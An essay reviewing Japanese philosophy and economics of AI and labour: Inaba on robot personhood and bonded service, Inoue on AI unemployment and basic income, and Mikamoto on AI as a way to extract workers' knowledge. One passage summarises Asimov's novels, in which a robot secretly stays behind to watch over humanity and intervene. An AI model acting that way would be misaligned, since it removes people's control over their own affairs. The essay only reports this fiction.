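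An AI manager could also offer each driver a different fare for the same trip, based on what that driver has accepted before. Nobody would give personal orders, but the posted price that freed Smith's tradesmen from a patron would be gone. The case for reification is good when rules and prices are public, apply to everyone and are open to challenge. AI can be just as impersonal without meeting any of these conditions. For this reason, Mikamoto (2021) examines how AI affects the quality of work, using Marx's idea of real subsumption, in which capital reorganises the work itself and takes knowledge and control from workers.

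### Persons, things and animals

Chapter 5 begins with the "dismantling" of the person/thing division, the rule that everything is either a person, who holds rights, or a thing, which someone can own. *ロボットは人格か、モノか、それ以外か* (Shimizu 2025), a review of David Gunkel's *Person, Thing, Robot*, traces the division to the Roman jurist Gaius. The two categories were never fully separate, since Gaius discussed slaves under the law of persons but also listed them with land and oxen among the things an owner could transfer.

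Inaba described the modern distinction between persons and things in *宇宙倫理・ロボット倫理・ヒューマン・エンハンスメント倫理の交差点*, a paper on where the ethics of space, robots and human enhancement meet. The paper is undated, but the latest works it cites are from 2013. He wrote that modern society gave all human beings the same moral and legal status. It classed everything else, living or not, as things, which it divided into owned and ownerless and excluded from moral concern.

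The division between persons and things affects who is liable for harm, who can claim compensation and what can be sold. Suppose a courier, a dog and a delivery robot each knock over a cyclist in Japan. The courier owes damages if he was careless, and his employer usually does too. Neither the dog nor the robot can owe damages. The dog's keeper pays unless the keeper took reasonable care, while the cyclist hit by the robot has to find a careless operator or a defect in the product. If a car hits all three, the courier can sue for his injuries, but only the owners of the dog and the robot can claim anything for them. Unlike the courier, the dog and the robot can also be sold by their owners.

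Dogs already fit badly into the division between persons and things because, unlike robots of this kind, they feel pain and act on their own. Laws against cruelty protect a dog without giving it any claim of its own. *“Sentience” and “Speciesism”*, an article in Asia Research News, sets out the argument that the interests of any being that can feel deserve equal consideration, whatever its species and whether or not it can reason or speak. According to the article, this raises the status of animals and lowers that of humans. People have also used the line between human and animal to rank other people. Osa (2023), commenting on a symposium about humans and animals in Japanese thought, treats theories of race as a typical case.

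Inaba allows animals welfare but not rights in the strict sense, because nobody can hold them responsible for anything. This reasoning is weak, because a baby has rights but no responsibilities. In a survey of the debate on robots, Inohara (2022) separates two questions that Inaba joins here: whether a robot can bear responsibility, and whether people owe it moral concern.

### Inaba's robots

Inaba came to the subject of robots by thinking about space travel. A probe near another star would wait years for a reply from Earth, so it would have to make its own decisions. If it met intelligent life, it would need something like a human mind. He leaves aside whether engineers could build such a robot and asks what people would owe it. If people could not help treating it as human, he says, it would count as human.

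Buying a robot of this kind would be buying a slave. A manufacturer could free each robot as soon as it was finished, but would then have no way to recover the cost. Inaba does not think that space exploration justifies building persons for a fixed purpose and making them serve it, either. He proposes treating the robot like a child. Parents may hope that a child will take over the family business, but they may not force the child to do so. People could likewise keep a robot for a limited time, on condition that they later release it. He compares this to indentured servants and freed slaves. Once the robot had repaid the investment, the owner would give up ownership and offer it an ordinary employment contract, provided that it wanted freedom and could manage it.

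Whether the robot ever buys its freedom depends on who keeps the accounts. Suppose it costs 30 million yen and earns 5 million a year after upkeep. At 5% interest, it pays off its price in a little over seven years. If the owner charges it another 3.5 million yen a year for upkeep, the remaining 1.5 million covers only the interest, and the robot never goes free. Employers have trapped human workers in debt this way. Inaba expects robots to suffer even worse abuses than slaves and servants did, and says the arrangement would need both goodwill from people and robots that press their own claims.

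He doubts that anyone will make many such robots, since people who want a person around can have or adopt a child. Most autonomous robots will be more like sheepdogs, which can work unsupervised but can't act as anyone's agent or take responsibility. He thinks these may be the harder case, because there is no ready rule for something between a tool, which has no claims, and a person, who has full rights. Rights and duties cannot be the central ideas here, so he turns to virtue ethics, which starts from the character of the person acting, and proposes "care" and "training" as its key terms. Philosophers have since applied virtue ethics to chatbots. A chapter in *Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines two arguments for treating chatbots considerately, one about cultivating good character and one about the character a person already has.

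The headings of the 2019 book don't cover the plan for bonded service or the discussion of space travel. Inaba continued this work in *宇宙倫理学入門* (2016), an introduction to space ethics, and KAKEN, Japan's database of research grants, lists talks he gave in 2018 on parallels between space ethics and robot ethics. In the paper, he assumes that a liberal order with equal basic rights will last. Reviewing the 2016 book, Oba (2018) objected that liberalism may not last, because people may be unable to keep the freedoms they have on Earth on a spaceship where one person can kill everybody by making a hole in the wall.

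### How ranks could return

The paper does not predict that AI will bring back ranks among people. The book comes closer to this subject, with one heading on virtue and status and another on AI and the status system. Status here means the rights and duties that someone has as a noble, a wife or a slave, without having agreed to them. In 1861, the legal historian Henry Maine described the development of law as a movement from status to contract.

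An AI that was partly a person would again need a status, with rights that followed from what kind of thing it was. It might have a right to repairs but no right to refuse work. Lawmakers would have to explain why it had these rights and no others, and the obvious reason would be its abilities. But people's abilities differ too. If reasoning well earns a machine more rights, it is hard to explain why a person who reasons badly should have as many as everyone else. Human enhancement would add to this difficulty, and Inaba's paper treats modified humans and person-like robots as much the same moral problem.

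Basing an AI's standing on people's relations with it would avoid this difficulty. Inohara describes this "relational approach" as a way around the unpromising search for facts about a robot's consciousness. But then an AI's standing would depend on whether people liked it, much as a servant's once depended on whether the household liked them. Virtue ethics has a similar history. Aristotle thought that masters, wives, children and slaves each had their own kind of virtue, so a person could be good at being a slave. An ethics of care and training suits unequal relations and can make them kinder while leaving them just as unequal.

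Humans would not necessarily be at the top. In an essay for Morioka's collection *Artificial Intelligence, Robots, and Philosophy* (2023), which he finished in spring 2020, Inaba discusses Isaac Asimov's novels, where robots serve people so well that people grow weak, like Hegel's master. The robots withdraw for the good of humanity, but one stays in hiding to watch over people and intervene if necessary. People under such a guardian would be in the position of well-kept animals. Inaba's heading "people and animals, people as animals" may refer to this possibility.

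None of this makes ranks inevitable. Children have fewer legal powers than adults, and companies can own property but not vote, yet neither has brought back a society of ranks. Every adult was once a child, and a company acts only through people. An AI that could feel and act for itself but remained in a lower class for as long as it existed would be much closer to a serf. The danger is greatest if the law gives AI a general legal status based on ability, and smaller if it grants specific powers for specific purposes.

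The next two headings are the Internet of Things, the network of everyday objects with sensors and connections, and "second nature". Hegel used "second nature" for laws and customs that people have made and then live in as if they were natural. Lukács used it more critically, for a social world that confronts people like a law of nature. Connected objects can give that confrontation a physical form. A tenant who is late with the rent can argue with a landlord, but not with a lock that has stopped opening. Such objects also blur the division between persons and things by weakening the owner's control. If a car's maker can switch it off remotely, the driver who bought it does not control it as owners usually do.

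### AI and capital

In the epilogue, Inaba discusses AI and the choice between capitalism and socialism, and asks what capitalism is. If capitalism means, as it did for Marx, that owners of capital profit by hiring wage workers, a fully automated economy would not be capitalist. If it means private ownership and production for profit, such an economy could be more capitalist than any before it. In the robot paper, Inaba expects a civilisation based on markets and the rule of law to survive the arrival of advanced robots, which fits the second definition better.

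The case against socialism used to rest largely on the problem of economic calculation. Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that planners who owned every machine could not identify the cheapest way to make something, because machines that nobody buys or sells have no prices. Oskar Lange replied that planners could set prices themselves and adjust them after every shortage or surplus, and in 1967 he added that computers would make this quick. But Friedrich Hayek had pointed out in 1945 that much of the necessary knowledge is local and short-lived, such as the news that a ship is about to leave half empty. People act on this knowledge without reporting it to a planner.

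AI weakens Hayek's objection to central planning, since sensors and language models can collect much of the knowledge that used to stay in people's heads. It helps less when a factory manager hides spare capacity to get an easier target, and it cannot settle whether a country should build hospitals or roads. Weber warned in 1918 that without private owners, workers would face an even more powerful bureaucracy, and an AI planner would not remove that problem. So far, information technology has mostly helped private planning, by letting firms coordinate factories in several countries. Inaba follows the question of definition with a heading on globalisation and the information revolution.

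The last heading is "AI and capital". A loom is capital that needs a weaver, but an AI able to do all of the weaver's work would be both capital and labour. Matteo Pasquinelli argues that algorithms imitate labour and that internet monopolies profit from knowledge people produced together. DataEthics' *AI and the Commodification of Collective Knowledge* discusses his book *The Eye of the Master*. Who should get what an AI makes depends on whether the AI is a person or a thing. The owner of a thing gets everything it makes, as Locke's master got the turf his servant cut. But nobody can own a person, so if the law recognised an AI as a person, it would stop being capital and its owner would lose a great deal.

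At the end of the robot paper, Inaba asks what comparative advantage people would have left if artificial persons became better at everything. They would always have one, but it might not be worth much. Suppose an AI costs 100 yen an hour to run and can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals in an hour, while a person can write one report or cook two meals. The person has a comparative advantage in cooking, because the AI could write five reports in the time it takes to cook a meal, while the person could write only half of one. But if anyone can run another AI at the same price, a meal sells for about 5 yen, and the person earns 10 yen an hour.

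The paper also discusses Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, in which people have themselves copied into software to live on after death. The copies run too slowly to compete for work, so they pay for computing time out of investments they made while alive. Only the very rich can count on running at full speed, and when computing becomes expensive the others have to slow down or stop. A person who could earn only 10 yen an hour would similarly need to own capital or have a claim on somebody else's.

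## Reception in Japan and competing Japanese accounts

About ten web searches found no review of *The Philosophy of Labor in the Age of AI*, no reader's comment on it and no academic work citing it. The searches did not cover Japan's reader-review sites or newspaper archives, so reviews may well exist.

Two other Japanese scholars have answered Inaba's question of whether AI affects work as earlier machines did. Tomohiro Inoue, a macroeconomist at Komazawa University, thinks AI will soon do something that no earlier machine could. Satomi Mikamoto, who teaches at Fukushima University, thinks AI largely continues what earlier machines did, and that people who only count jobs miss its main effect. Neither Inoue's 2025 article nor Mikamoto's 2021 paper mentions Inaba.

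### Inoue on AI unemployment

Past machines put many people out of work, but the unemployment was local and temporary. Inoue thinks this was because workers are versatile, so those who lost their jobs could learn others that the machines could not do. A shogi program, for example, can only play shogi, while a person can learn shogi, do office work and talk to customers.

Inoue explains the economic side of this in *2050年の未来社会における仕事の在り方*, a set of slides for Japan's communications ministry. As with Ricardo's stockings, a trade loses jobs once sales grow more slowly than output per worker, and Inoue thinks this happens when people have as much of the product as they want. Workers moved from farms to factories when this happened to food, and from factories to services when it happened to manufactured goods. Software and AI are now doing the same to services, and Inoue's diagram shows the next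 sector as a question mark.

He worries that when a new kind of work appears, general AI will already be doing it, not that people will run out of things to want. He uses "general AI" to mean software that can do nearly everything people do on a computer, at least as well as the average professional. It need not be smarter than the smartest person, because the breadth of workers' abilities protected them in the past.

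This challenges the summary of Inaba's book, which describes AI and jobs as an "old yet new problem". Several topics in Inaba's third chapter, such as imperfect labour markets and human capital, help to explain why some people struggle to move from one job to the next. These topics matter much less if general AI can also do the next job, and at a lower cost than a person.

Inoue expects AI to affect office workers first. Software costs little to copy, whereas robots have to be bought, maintained and powered, and they still have trouble picking up a ripe tomato or folding a shirt. Japan already has too many people looking for office work. In 2025 there were about 0.32 openings per applicant for general clerical jobs and about five for construction jobs. Inoue would like people to move into construction, care and restaurant work, with better pay and status for those who do. He also thinks Japanese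 schools and parents push too many young people towards office jobs.

This remedy conflicts with his expectation that general-purpose robots will arrive at some point in the 2030s. Even if they spread slowly, a clerk who retrains as a builder at 35 has thirty years of work left, and robots could take over building work in that time.

Inoue thinks some office work will survive even general AI, because software learns only from tastes and needs that people have already expressed. An AI trained on every painting made before Impressionism would have had no evidence that people would like Impressionism, and an AI that had never been told about itching would not have invented the back-scratcher. People can consult their own bodies and brains, so he expects them to keep the job of deciding what to make and telling AI to make it, which he calls direction work. In the slides he adds that people who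 fear AI will run out of control cannot also expect it to take every job, because as long as that danger exists, people will have to make the important decisions.

These arguments support some human work, but not necessarily much. A company can have AI generate a thousand gadgets and pay a few hundred people to try them, which uses their sensations without asking them to direct anything. Inoue's own film-making example suggests the same. He imagines an animated feature that once took a director and fifty illustrators a year, but that a director with AI could finish in about a month. If all 51 people became directors and worked at that speed, they would make about 600 films a year, few of which would find an audience. In the article, Inoue celebrates a time when anyone can be a director, but in the slides he asks whether more than a handful could make a living from it.

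In the slides, Inoue also predicts a shift from regular employment to short jobs done by individuals and small firms. Some of these jobs would be creative, and others would be "ghost work", such as labelling violent images so that an AI can recognise them. He cites an estimate by Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri that ghost work of some kind could replace 60% of the world's jobs by 2055. In the legal terms of Inaba's second chapter, many people would move from employment to contracts for work and take on the risk these carry.

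Inoue's model of a fully automated economy has no labour in it at all:

Y = AK

Output Y depends only on the stock of machines K, including AI and robots, and on how productive they are, A. Each year people invest a share s of output in new machines, and a share δ of the old ones wears out. If technology improves at a rate g, output grows at the rate

sA − δ + g

If s is 20%, A is 0.4, δ is 5% and g is 2%, output grows by 8 − 5 + 2 = 5% a year. After 35 years of technical progress, A has doubled and growth has reached about 13%. Growth speeds up because the machines run without workers. In an ordinary economy, extra machines add less and less because there are only so many people to work with them.

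The equation does not determine who receives the output or who buys it. People without wages buy less, and Inoue warned in a 2016 book that demand might fall so far behind supply that it would cause a severe deflationary slump. He proposes a basic income, an unconditional payment to everyone. At his example of 70,000 yen a month, paying some 120 million people would cost about 100 trillion yen a year, which would be a heavy burden today but a light one after a few decades of such growth. He expects that by 2050 only a small minority will work in creative jobs, management and personal care, while most people will build their lives around family, hobbies and play.

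Inaba's epilogue, whose heading refers to AI and capital, addresses the same situation, in which a machine does the work as well as helping with it. Inoue would leave ownership of the machines unchanged and tax what they produce. That would give people an income, but the owners would need the public less than employers need their workers, and a basic income lasts only as long as voters can defend it.

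### Mikamoto on knowledge at work

Mikamoto thinks both pessimists and optimists about the number of jobs pay too little attention to what people do in the jobs that remain. She starts from the fact that people plan work before they carry it out. A craftsman does both. Under what Marx called formal subsumption, he does them for an employer, who can give him orders but may not know the trade well enough to say how the work should be done or how long it should take. Real subsumption begins when the employer reorganises the work so that it no longer depends on the craftsman's knowledge.

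This distinction adds to the discussion of employment law in Inaba's second chapter. A contract gives an employer the right to direct the work, but an employer who doesn't understand the work can't make much use of that right.

Mikamoto extends the argument of Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Braverman argued that Frederick Taylor's "scientific management" separated planning from execution. Managers studied how skilled workers did a job, broke it into set tasks and kept the planning for themselves. Workers had good reason to resist, since their knowledge allowed them to argue about speed and method. On this reading, much of management consists of getting that knowledge from workers despite their resistance.

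Drawing on newspaper reports and published case studies, Mikamoto finds AI doing three things in Japanese workplaces.

- It searches. In a call-centre trial, software listened to the customer and put the best answer on the operator's screen. In another test, AI checked contracts in 26 seconds with 94% accuracy, while twenty experienced lawyers took 92 minutes on average and reached 85%.
- It raises alerts. Sensors in nurseries sound an alarm if a sleeping child lies face down for a minute or stops moving for twenty seconds.
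- It makes expert skill unnecessary. At the drinks company Suntory, several experienced planners used to spend about 40 hours a week on the production plan. A system developed with Hitachi makes one in about an hour.

Software that does much the same thing affects workers in different ways. The operator now reads out an answer the machine has found, but the lawyer still decides what to do about the faulty clause. Nursery staff still judge what a child needs, and one said the sensors were a comfort. Mikamoto warns, however, that employers could use alerts as a reason to hire fewer or less qualified staff. In *Real Subsumption and AI*, Mikamoto also defends Braverman against critics who reduce his theory to "deskilling". She cites John Bellamy Foster, who thinks Braverman's real subject was the polarisation of working conditions. The difference between the lawyer's work and the operator's is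 a good example of that polarisation.

The production plans matter most to her argument. In the past, a firm that wanted to automate planning had to interview its experts and turn their answers into rules. At the steelmaker now called Nippon Steel, the rules never captured everything the experts considered, and they went out of date whenever the products changed. The alternative was to store the experts' plans and train a model on them. The planners then hand over their knowledge by doing their jobs, without having to agree to explain it. Mikamoto concludes that AI itself functions as management, since it moves knowledge from workers to the firm while avoiding most of the conflict.

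This is a convincing account of how workers can lose bargaining power without losing their jobs. Mikamoto also gives the example of taxi drivers, which shows why employment figures may not reflect the change. Software trained on records of past trips predicts where passengers will be, and is meant to help beginners earn as efficiently as veterans. If it works, the veterans may keep their jobs, but the company needs their knowledge of the city less.

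The theory is better developed than the evidence for it. Press reports on new systems tend to repeat company claims, and Mikamoto acknowledges that a government survey found only 14.1% of Japanese firms using AI. The reports give the hours saved at Suntory but not what happened to the planners' pay or influence. A model trained on old plans may also do badly when a factory changes, so the firm may have to keep a few people who can plan without it. Mikamoto herself distinguishes the patterns a model finds from a skilled worker's reasoning.

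Inoue and Mikamoto disagree most sharply about who will plan the work. Inoue expects people to decide what to make and machines to carry it out, whereas at Suntory a machine makes the plan and people carry it out. Both can be right, because who plans depends a good deal on who controls the system. A film-maker who pays for an AI service can tell it what to do, while a factory worker whose employer has bought one takes instructions from it.

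Inaba's third chapter discusses AI under the heading of employment, and his fourth returns to alienation. Mikamoto's argument makes that separation hard to maintain, because the same system can take a worker's knowledge and make the worker easier to replace. It also raises a difficulty for Inaba's fifth chapter, which seems to look for the real problem in machines that might become persons. The systems at Suntory and Nippon Steel have no claim to be persons and work only within limits that people set. Inaba may cover some of the same ground, however, since one of his headings is on AI and changes in production.

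Mikamoto does not want to get rid of the algorithms. She cites Deliveroo riders in Belgium who reportedly went on strike to demand control of the algorithm that managed them. She developed the argument in a 2024 book, *AI時代の労働の自律性と資本の統制*, which includes interviews with 19 IT engineers. Those who understood a whole project could negotiate with their managers, for instance by asking for more time than they needed, while others had to accept deadlines they thought absurd. Mikamoto sees this as a small sign that workers could win back control by regaining knowledge.

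Eiji Kyotani (2026), a sociologist of labour who reviewed the book, accepts the finding but doubts the conclusion. An engineer who learns more may just get a better appraisal, and competition for appraisals strengthens management. Kyotani argues that only collective action can limit the pace and amount of work for everyone, including people with little bargaining power, and that the book does not explain how individual knowledge becomes collective power. The objection is strong, and AI makes it stronger. If a firm can learn the job from the records of everyone who does it, one engineer's expertise gives very little protection, whereas the riders had some power because they stopped work together.

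### Inaba's later books

Inaba returned to capitalism, the subject of the 2019 epilogue, in *AI時代の資本主義の哲学* (2022). The title alone doesn't show which definition of capitalism he settled on, or whether he thinks it can survive without wage labour.

Inaba's next book on the future of humanity in the same Kodansha series, *滅亡するかもしれない人類のための倫理学* ("ethics for a humanity that may perish"), appeared in September 2025. Its library record lists longtermism, transhumanism and expansion into space as subjects. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is among the most important things people can do now. The book opens with Hayao Miyazaki's *Nausicaä of the Valley of the Wind*, then turns to Peter Singer and utilitarianism. None of the record's headings concerns labour or capital, though both bear on the subjects it lists.

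If people who will live in a thousand years count as much as people alive today, the present generation has a reason to consume less and build up more capital for them. In 1928 the economist Frank Ramsey calculated how much a society should save if it weighted all generations equally, and got a figure far above what anyone would normally suggest. Much of that saving would come out of what workers could otherwise spend.

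Transhumanists want to use technology to extend human abilities, which would turn human capital into something an employer could buy and install. If a firm paid for an implant that doubled an engineer's speed, it could not take the implant back when the engineer resigned. The firm would therefore want a contract, much like the one Inaba once proposed for robots, that kept the engineer there until the work had covered the implant's cost.
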